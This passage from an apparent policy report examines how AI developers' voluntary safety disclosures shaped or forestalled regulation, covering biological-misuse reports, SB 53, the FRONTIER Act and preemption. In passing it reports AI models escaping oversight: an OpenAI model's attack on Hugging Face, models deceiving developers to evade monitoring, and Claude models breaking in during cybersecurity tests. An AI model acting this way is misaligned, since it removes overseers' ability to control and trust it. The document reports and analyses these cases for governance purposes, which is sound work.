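Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, was more alarmed than Anthropic. He told the New York Times that the report contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, as saying that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya work was meant for a weapon. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected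 to leaving companies to make such judgements without democratic oversight, according to ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

Representative Greg Casar made a similar complaint, saying that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (Common Dreams, *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*, 2026). No federal law requires a developer to look for biological misuse or to report what it finds, which supports his complaint. But Casar was already campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, so his reply doesn't show that the report changed his mind.

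The report also came out two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, which most members of Congress were talking about. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members called for action that week, with proposals ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a special committee on AI. Republican leaders showed no urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and they went on to win one.

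No agency appears to have announced a measure in response to the five cases. The DNA policy came eight weeks after the disclosure, but it was already overdue. The White House had issued another overdue policy under the same order on 28 July, six weeks before the disclosure, so officials seem to have been working through a backlog. The July policy restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and some research abroad (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

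Governments may also have acted in secret. Anthropic discovered or shut down at least four of the five cases in May. It gave its chikungunya findings to government authorities that month, nearly four months before the public heard of the case. Any intelligence or diplomatic response would probably be classified.

### Why cyber moved faster

The government issued an executive order on frontier models eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. Almost 18 months after the Opus 4 decision, its closest equivalent for biology was a DNA policy that imposes no requirements on AI developers. The executive order doesn't fill this gap because it wouldn't cover a model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking.

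The same administration handled both subjects, so its dislike of regulation can't explain why it treated them differently. Biden's order also shows that governments don't always act slowly on biological risks.

Visible proof is probably the most important difference. Software companies could check Mythos's discoveries against their own code, and Mozilla could count the bugs it fixed. Nobody can safely check a claim about a biological weapon that way. Volz gives the lack of real-world examples as one reason biological misuse had attracted less attention than cyberattacks. Anthropic then supplied five examples and officials still did little in public, but none of the cases had a victim or a proven intention to cause harm, so they were much weaker proof than a working attack on a computer.

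Experts also disagree about the evidence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that companies' safety assessments create false confidence by assuming that weapon-makers need hands-on skill. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives through complex chemistry. An article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026) accepts that AI can lower some barriers but argues that real-world testing and delivery are still the biggest obstacles. The two positions are partly compatible, since AI could raise the risk of an attack even if delivery remained the hardest part. Officials who want to delay action can still cite the dispute as a reason.

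In a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or that it will within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The figure doesn't show how many experts consider today's models dangerous, because it combines those who see a danger now with those who only expect one. The experts mainly feared that AI would help less skilled groups and states, whereas Anthropic's five cases involved trained scientists, several with state support.

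Lobbying only partly explains why governments have responded differently to cyber and biological risks. Banks and software companies had an interest in fixing the flaws Mythos found, and government agencies wanted to use the model. But DNA suppliers have an interest in regulation too, and have lobbied for it without getting a law. The suppliers' support may help explain why officials chose to regulate DNA. No comparable industry is asking the government to test AI models for biological risks.

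Both fields also had a defensive measure ready, so the lack of one can't explain the delay. In cyber, the government could give defenders early access to a model to repair their software. In biology, officials had been refining DNA screening since 2010. But screening addresses its threat much less well than software repair does. Repairing a flaw stops the attack that depended on it, whereas American screening rules would have done little about Anthropic's five cases, because the scientists worked abroad without American grants and the bird flu group probably had the virus already. Hopkins thinks that rules for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen as well, but a state laboratory could still make its own DNA. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparations, which help against any pandemic but take far longer than a software repair.

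Secrecy makes biological risks harder to address in public. Anthropic withheld technical details in both cybersecurity and biology, but a company can publish a software flaw once someone has fixed it, while a method for making a virus more dangerous never becomes safe to publish that way. Anthropic also left out the countries and institutions in its biological cases, so members of Congress who read the public report couldn't tell which governments to question or sanction. But secrecy can't be the main reason for the executive branch's inaction, because the executive branch received more information than the public did.

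### Radiological and nuclear risks

Companies publish far less about radiological and nuclear weapons. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei named nuclear technology among his concerns and wanted testing to prioritize the misuse of radiological materials, but he presented no findings on either. Biden's order required the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models' output could pose nuclear or other threats. Anthropic still leaves its nuclear and radiological testing to a government agency and receives only high-level results. Its September report covers seven kinds of misuse, none of them nuclear or radiological, although one conventional-weapons case included plans for a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km.

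The law is much of the reason AI companies disclose so little about nuclear weapons risks. The United States treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces it, so a company can't publish a detailed test of its model's knowledge of the subject and usually can't even possess the test questions. Companies may also see less need for such a test, because a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot can't supply.

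Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are simpler than nuclear weapons, and less of the relevant knowledge is classified. Companies could therefore disclose more about them, at least how their models scored. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the government's tests found nothing or found something too dangerous to describe.

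## Have voluntary disclosures become law?

Laws in American states and the European Union require AI companies to publish much of what the leading developers were already publishing by choice. Writing a voluntary practice into law is called codification. Neither the June order on frontier models nor the DNA policy requires AI companies to publish anything.

California lawmakers used companies' disclosures both as evidence that a danger is real and as a template for what every company must publish.

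### Company findings as evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how the state should govern generative AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. The group neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. It adopted an international panel's distinction between harms with clear evidence, such as scams, and harms with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control.

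They relied heavily on the companies' own disclosures to show that the evidence had grown since the veto. "Frontier AI companies' own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories," they wrote. They cited Anthropic's warning that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, and its decision three months later to apply them to Claude Opus 4. They quoted OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. They also cited the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had not published when it first released the model. Google wrote in the card that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and that a revision within months might reach the critical level.

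None of these companies said that its model was definitely dangerous. Anthropic later concluded that such uncertain findings make a weak case to outsiders. They were still useful to a working group that wanted to know whether a risk was growing and didn't need proof that it had arrived. The hedged wording was also easy to misstate. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", where the second "not" reverses the meaning.

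The findings probably strengthened the group's recommendations rather than prompting them. The group had already called for more transparency in a March 2025 draft, before OpenAI's April warning and Anthropic's release of Opus 4. It mainly argued that outsiders knew too little about how companies trained, tested and secured their models. It compared this with the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had known about harms and misrepresented them to the public. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of doing the same. They noted that many had published safety frameworks, and that it remained to be seen whether the companies would follow them.

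State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill pending, SB 53. It protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing service. In July 2025, three weeks after the final report, he added the transparency duties and said he was following the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill in September. The act's opening findings credit the group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word.

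The report's influence on the law is therefore well documented, and so is the companies' influence on one part of the report. It's harder to show that the companies' findings changed the law. Wiener had wanted to regulate frontier models since early 2024, and he would probably have proposed something similar even if Anthropic and OpenAI had reported nothing alarming that spring. The findings are more likely to have swayed Newsom, who had vetoed the earlier bill, but the new bill was also much milder.

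### Company documents as a template

The findings in SB 53 also state that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law, as does SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in spring 2026. In the EU, the AI Act sets binding duties, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. A developer can decline to sign the Code, but it must then show regulators that it complies with the Act another way.

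Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state measures with a federal draft from June 2026. The table below compares them and the EU's rules with earlier voluntary practice.

| | Voluntary practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published by twelve companies by the end of 2025 | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow | Must give to regulators; public summary only where needed |
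| Report with a new model | System card, sometimes late or missing | Required by the release date | Required by the release date | Required by the release date | Goes to regulators |
| Serious incidents | Company decides | To the state within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours | To the state within 72 hours | To regulators within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | By invitation | Must say whether it used one | Must say whether it used one | Independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
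| Highest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | From 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The framework and the new-model report that the states require closely resemble the safety frameworks and system cards that developers publish voluntarily. The states require the framework to set out the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk and what the developer does when a model reaches them. Anthropic organised its first policy the same way in 2023. The states also let each developer choose its own thresholds, as the voluntary frameworks do.

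SB 53's biggest addition to voluntary disclosure is that a company must follow the framework it publishes. Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary policy at any time, with criticism as the only consequence. Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain why it made the change. Publishing a report late is also a violation, so Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was late, would have broken the law.

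The states also created reporting channels that no company could have set up alone. Developers and members of the public can report incidents to a state office, and large developers must send that office summaries of the risks from models that only their staff use. California also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers, and the Illinois bill would do the same.

The laws' omissions matter more for the quality of the disclosures. California and New York don't define how much risk is too much, so a developer with vague thresholds can comply by following them. SaferAI gave all twelve frameworks low scores for defining how much risk the company would accept, and SB 53 alone would not have raised those scores. The laws also don't require companies to publish threat reports or an overall rating of risk across all their models. All of them allow redactions for trade secrets and security.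 The EU requires more analysis than the states do, but most of it goes to regulators and little of it is made public.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. The loss-of-control clause in California's law covers only cases that cause death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it under that clause. OpenAI might have had to report it under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is similarly unclear whether the law would cover the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests, so a developer that disclosed only what California requires could arguably have kept all four quiet.

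### The first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and outsiders can see only part of how it is working. Incident reports and summaries about internal models go to the state in confidence. California will publish its first annual digest of incidents, anonymized and aggregated, in 2027. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August.

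The published frameworks suggest that companies respond to the legal wording. Anthropic's compliance framework covers more dangers than its voluntary policy, which benefits readers. But Anthropic now publishes two sets of promises and has to pay closer attention to the legal one.

In their dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project and OpenAI read an ambiguous passage of OpenAI's framework differently, which shows how a promise can remain vague after the law makes it enforceable. If the policy had been only voluntary, the two sides could only have kept arguing in public. SB 53 allows the attorney general to take the dispute to court, but he would still have to persuade a judge that the Midas Project's reading was correct.

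California sued OpenAI in November over Hugging Face, alleging public nuisance and deception, and sought fines far below SB 53's limit. For now, older laws on deception and public harm may be the easier way to punish a developer, partly because they don't depend on how the developer worded its framework.

### Did Anthropic's policy shape these laws?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, had "helped to inform" early AI policy. It named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code as examples, and said its scaling policy was meant to encourage such rules.

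California began requiring developers to publish frameworks about two years after Anthropic issued the first one, and it required many of the same components. The state's legislators said they were building on industry practice. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, which made it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier developer could accept the bill.

The laws might have looked the same without Anthropic. METR had proposed such frameworks before any company published one. Governments then asked for them directly at the Seoul summit in 2024, so by the time California acted, the idea had official backing in several countries.

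The same experts also worked on several of these documents. Bommasani, the first author of the California Report, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed a draft of the report, chaired one of the Code's working groups. Other reviewers included Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, who have each helped write proposals for what developers should report and to whom. These people knew the companies' frameworks well, but they had their own views about what a good one should contain. If the laws resemble each other, shared advisers explain it at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

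Legislators may simply have chosen requirements that companies would tolerate. SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, failed after most of the industry fought it. SB 53 passed, and it mainly required large developers to do in public what most of them were already doing. If so, the voluntary frameworks mattered because they showed that companies could comply easily, and a framework from OpenAI would have had the same effect as one from Anthropic.

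Willingness explains the California law best and the Illinois law less well. No company routinely had independent audits when the Illinois legislature voted to require them. New York and Illinois also set a three-day reporting deadline, much shorter than California's. Once one state had turned the accepted practice into law, others could add to it. That pattern favours a broader version of Anthropic's claim, in which voluntary disclosure made the first law easier to pass and that law made stricter ones easier to propose.

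Anthropic thinks its policy succeeded as a model for others but mostly failed to create agreement about the risks, which fits the record fairly well. The California Report is a partial exception, since the disclosed evidence had some influence on it. But legislators could copy a framework without deciding whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, which is a considerable advantage for a politician facing divided experts.

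### "Transparency alone is not sufficient"

Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote transparency rules, but by June 2026 it wanted federal law to go further. It wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposed that developers also be required to pay for independent evaluation and answer to an agency with power to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026).

The duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. The spending test would cover a company that has a dangerous model but few customers. Developers would publish a framework, a system card with each significantly more capable model, and a risk report every six months. The proposals cover four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research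 that could make the other three worse. They omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's law covers.

Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, test the best models and publish a review that also judges whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. This would partly address the objection to METR's current role, because Anthropic would no longer choose its own reviewer.

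The proposals also include a demanding test for redaction. A reader of the public risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who had seen everything. Anthropic's August report did not clearly pass this test, judging by METR's comparison of the public and private versions.

Anthropic is less definite about what should happen when a model is too dangerous. The options it lists include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer has corrected a violation, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. It also lists ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or allowing it to act only on listed violations. These violations include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant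 risk of catastrophe. The second restraint would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so the developer or the evaluator would have to recognise a dangerous model first. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist.

Some of Anthropic's proposals would require less of it than existing law does. It proposes allowing 15 days to report an incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow three. Like California, it would count loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured.

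OpenAI, Google and Meta have instead sought to limit state regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government, and Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or made a testing agreement with CAISI. OpenAI and Google both signed the Code, although Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. That summer Meta also set up a political group in California to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation.

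The companies agree more about what developers should do than about whether the law should require it. OpenAI and Google promised outside audits and board oversight when they signed President Trump's voluntary accord in September 2026, and Anthropic's proposals would require much the same. But a company can leave the accord, while under Anthropic's proposals it would face penalties for skipping the audit.

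### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The state template reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined rules for frontier models with provisions on layoffs, education and fraud. It would also give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). At present an administration can reshape the centre as it likes, as the Trump administration did by renaming it.

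Large developers would have to publish a framework and report incidents within 15 days, as in California. Every six months, they would also have to bring in an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government, to check whether they were complying with the law and whether their safeguards were good enough. The Future of Privacy Forum describes such auditors as a middle ground between companies judging themselves and the government judging them directly.

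On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill came out of the larger draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) places more duties on developers as they grow.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
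|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a framework; get a yearly audit of whether it did; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal models |
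| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

In the yearly audit, an auditor who finds that a company kept every promise in a weak framework must report that it complied. The licensed verifier, by contrast, has to judge the framework itself, and sends its report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company can't soften it first. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California leaves to the companies.

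The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is loose, however. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that believes its model will cure diseases could accept a lot of risk. There is no agreed way to estimate the benefits or the risk, so verifiers would apply their own judgement, as METR does now, but with a legal right to see the evidence.

The bill would cover several situations that existing laws handle poorly. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would qualify. Officials could challenge a redaction in a verifier's report, and the Commerce Department would decide whether it was justified. A developer could delay its public report if it gave a model to selected partners in confidence for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but it would have to send the report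 to the government by the time the partners got access.

It also goes well beyond disclosure. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if he found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect when the developer received it, and would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and any correction that would help. The directive that shut down Fable 5 in June gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic.

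That shutdown had already shown the need for a proper legal process. The Institute for Law & AI wrote a week later that the Great American AI Act was the best federal attempt so far to govern frontier models, but that Congress should not pass the draft without stronger federal powers and narrower limits on the states.

### Which laws would survive?

Federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, is the hardest part to agree on. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act would preempt much less. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people sell and use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety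 group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft distinguishes between AI development and use much as the White House does. In March the administration argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). The administration would have let states keep general laws on fraud and child protection.

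Although the preemption is narrow, it would affect disclosure heavily, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill all regulate development and are therefore the laws most likely to be preempted. As drafted, the act would have replaced New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with a 15-day one. But it would also have required audits nationwide, which California and New York don't. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how well the federal government would enforce the law, which a state would learn only after giving up its own statute.

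Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, and only for the functions that Congress had expressly taken over. It says states should keep all their powers if there is no strong federal law. In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state rules before any such federal law existed.

The FRONTIER Act moved closer to state law by adopting the 72-hour deadline. It would also let state attorneys general receive the reports if they choose, and sue over violations. The bill's sponsors still want to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

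### Congress before and after the election

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before Obernolte introduced the bill, too late to have inspired it, but the disclosure did affect later work on the bill. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

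In mid-September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to respond urgently to what they called "warning shots". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, cites the Hugging Face attack and warnings from AI companies' leaders and researchers as the reasons. This again followed the evidence route, and more quickly than in California. But Trahan and Obernolte had written their bill before most of those warnings, so the disclosures added urgency more than they prompted the legislation.

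Despite the urgency, none of the eleven AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

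The Democrats' victory in November changed who sets the agenda. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter asking the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI. Hickenlooper wanted support for outside evaluators, action on cyber and biological risks, and perhaps a select committee. Van Hollen answered within days. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that his plan would make independent evaluation of leading AI companies mandatory and hold developers liable for the risks they create. Both senators assume that companies' own reports need checking, a minority position in Congress when SB 53 passed.

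Some members of Congress want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) objects that the definitions would cover existing products. The FRONTIER Act lets a company build a model, report on it and continue unless officials find an imminent danger, whereas the ban would apply even if the company's report was favourable.

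A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, has wider support. Casar called it a priority for the next Congress, and Hickenlooper asked the Senate to consider one. Such a ban would still depend on disclosure, because officials would need to know how much of a company's research its models were doing. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence from METR's assessment in November.

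None of these bills can pass on Democratic votes alone. Hickenlooper expects his party to hold at most 56 Senate seats, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto if every senator votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the threat of a veto will push Congress towards light regulation, which his institute favours. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance than the ban because it has Republican sponsors and large developers in California already do part of what it requires. If Trump vetoed it, at least eleven Republican senators would have to vote to override him.

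## Do voluntary disclosures take the place of regulation?

Voluntary practice made California's law easier to pass, but it can also stop a law from passing. A legislator who sees companies testing their own models and publishing the results may decide that a law isn't worth the fight, or settle for a weaker one. Voluntary action by companies that makes regulation less likely or less strict is called forestalling, whether or not they intend that effect.

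### The economics of forestalling

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that a company can deter consumers from campaigning for a law by cleaning up voluntarily, much as it might deter a rival from entering its market. Campaigning is expensive, so consumers do it only if the law would be a big enough improvement on what they already have, and voluntary cleanup makes that improvement smaller. Data on toxic chemicals fit the theory, since firms released less when membership of conservation groups grew and regulation became more likely.

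Forestalling regulation doesn't hurt consumers in this model, because they could still have campaigned for it but decided that the company's offer was good enough. This conclusion depends on consumers knowing what the offer is worth, and with AI, outsiders often can't tell how well a safeguard works.

The public can also lose if legislators drop a law because a voluntary programme has made the issue seem less urgent. Suppose a law would cost a company 100, would be worth 100 to the public, and has a 60% chance of passing. The company can start a voluntary programme that costs 20and cuts the law's chance of passing to 20%. The programme is worth 30 to the public if the law fails. If the law passes anyway, the company pays for both and the public gets only the benefit of the law. Starting the programme therefore lowers the company's expected cost from 60 to 40, but it also lowers the public's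 expected benefit from 60 to 44.

| | Chance of a law | Company's expected cost | Public's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does nothing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| It starts a voluntary programme | 20% | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 24 = 44 |
| It discloses an alarming finding | 75% | 20 + 75 = 95 | 75 + 7.5 = 82.5 |

The programme leaves the company 20 better off and the public 16 worse off, even though it does some good. The public would have broken even if the programme had been worth 50 without a law. So a programme that forestalls a law can still leave both sides better off if it does enough good.

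In the last row, the company publishes an alarming finding along with the same safeguards, and the chance of a law rises to 75%. Its expected cost rises to 95, so it can't have published to avoid the law, unless it expected to reassure people and misjudged their reaction. It may have been sincere, or it may have wanted a law that would cost its rivals more. The law might also cost it much less than 100 if it already does most of what the law requires.

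*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds timing to the problem. In its model, a regulator would rather a company regulate itself, because enforcement is expensive. The company would rather do nothing, but prefers regulating itself to dealing with the regulator's paperwork. The regulator steps in only if it thinks the company is unlikely to act, while the company acts only if it thinks the regulator is about to step in. Neither can settle on a fixed plan, because the other would take advantage of it. Each therefore has some chance of acting at any moment, and the company stays unregulated until one of them does.

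A regulator can be willing to wait a long time for a company to regulate itself. Suppose self-regulation is worth 100 a year to the regulator, enforced regulation is worth 80 because enforcement costs 20, and the regulator discounts the future by 5% a year. The regulator would then be willing to wait for a company that takes up to five years, on average, to act. If enforcement costs 50, that limit rises to 20 years. At either limit, the delay cancels out everything the regulator saves by not enforcing a rule.

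Egorov and Harstad find that the possibility of self-regulation helps companies and hurts activists when a regulator is active, because activists would have got the same benefit sooner from a rule. Without an active regulator, the reverse is true, because self-regulation is then the most activists can get. Both situations exist in AI. Congress has been so unlikely to pass a law that campaigners for federal rules may have lost little by accepting voluntary frameworks. In California or the EU, where legislators were ready to act, campaigners could have lost much more by accepting them.

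Lyon and Salant have written about activists who press a single firm to change first. Once that firm has paid to cut its emissions, it wants its competitors to do the same and may support a law. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, two years after it published its own framework, fits this pattern. Forestalling theory would instead predict that a company with a voluntary policy would use it to argue against the law.

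### Environmental promises and support for strict rules

The most direct evidence on whether voluntary programmes weaken support for regulation comes from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, surveyed 1,708 American adults, about 4,100 environmental activists and about 1,500 government officials on six issues, including plastic packaging, insecticides and tuna fishing.

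People first rated their support for a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then rated it again after imagining that companies had volunteered to do something milder, such as using 30% or 70% recycled plastic. Either every company in the industry took part or only half did. The table shows the average change in support for the strict rule, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two groups of activists. The ranges cover the first, second and third issues each person considered.

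| Voluntary programme | Audubon Society supporters | Signers of a climate petition |
|---|---|---|
| Every company, ambitious | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| Every company, modest | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half the companies, ambitious | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, modest | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

Modest programmes also made voters and officials less keen on strict rules. The finding about activists is striking because they had joined a conservation group or signed a petition, so one might expect them to insist on the ban.

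The difference between whole and half industries is probably smaller than the table suggests, because everyone judged both versions in a row, which encourages people to treat them differently. When Malhotra and colleagues analysed only responses to the first version each Audubon supporter saw on the first issue, half-industry programmes lowered support by 6 to 8 points and whole-industry programmes by 17 to 19. They wrote in a 2017 draft that they found the effect only when nearly all companies joined, but in the published version they wrote that it was strongest then.

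The experiment also made it easy for voluntary steps to forestall regulation, because it asked people to suppose that the companies were taking those steps. People therefore had little reason to doubt that a promise would be kept. The officials' answers are weak evidence of how Congress would respond, because fewer than one in ten of those invited took part and more than three quarters worked in local government.

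Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found instead that when companies announced a change, public support for a law requiring it could go up. Their two studies covered practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation they considered is that a company's announcement prompts people to see the issue as needing regulation.

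These findings are compatible if people react differently to one company changing than to a whole industry changing. When one company changes, the others still need pressure to follow, and the first company's example shows that the change is affordable. A law may seem unnecessary once every company has changed. The strictness of the law matters too. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about bans that went much further. A voluntary programme could raise support for laws that match what companies already do and lower support for much stricter ones.

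A later test suggests that both effects are small. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with over 2,800 people, using real company pledges. Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to protect bees from insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. They also repeated the whole-industry test on insecticides, where the earlier study had found its largest effect, and found no effect in the full sample. Among people who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points.

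That is well short of the drops of 10 points or more in the original study. Kim and colleagues also used realistic pledges, so their results are probably a better guide to how the public reacts to an ordinary company announcement.

They also found evidence of two opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose a law, and this belief was associated with more support for one. These readers also thought that somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support.

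### Admitting a danger and promising to fix it

In all of these experiments, companies promised or made an improvement. By contrast, a company that admits its product is dangerous shows people that the problem is more serious than they thought, and gives them no reason to believe that anyone is solving it. Such an admission should therefore raise support for regulation, or at least not lower it.

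AI disclosures usually combine an admission of a problem with an account of what the company has done about it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said that it couldn't rule out a biological danger and that it had applied its strongest safeguards so far. Readers might conclude that models have become dangerous enough to need a law, or that Anthropic has the danger under control. Threat reports could also reassure people, because they describe misuse that the company stopped. The disclosure about the contractor filters is closer to a pure admission, because it showed that a safeguard people might have relied on was switched off for eleven months.

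An experiment could separate these effects by showing one group only the finding, another only the safeguards, and a third both. Until someone runs one, the environmental results apply better to safety frameworks, which are promises, than to alarming test results.

The finding about breadth of participation probably applies to disclosures as well. When one developer discloses a danger, readers do not learn whether its competitors have safeguards, so a law still seems useful. A joint pledge by all the leading developers is much more like the whole-industry programmes in the first experiment, so it is more likely to forestall a law. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is a pledge of this kind.

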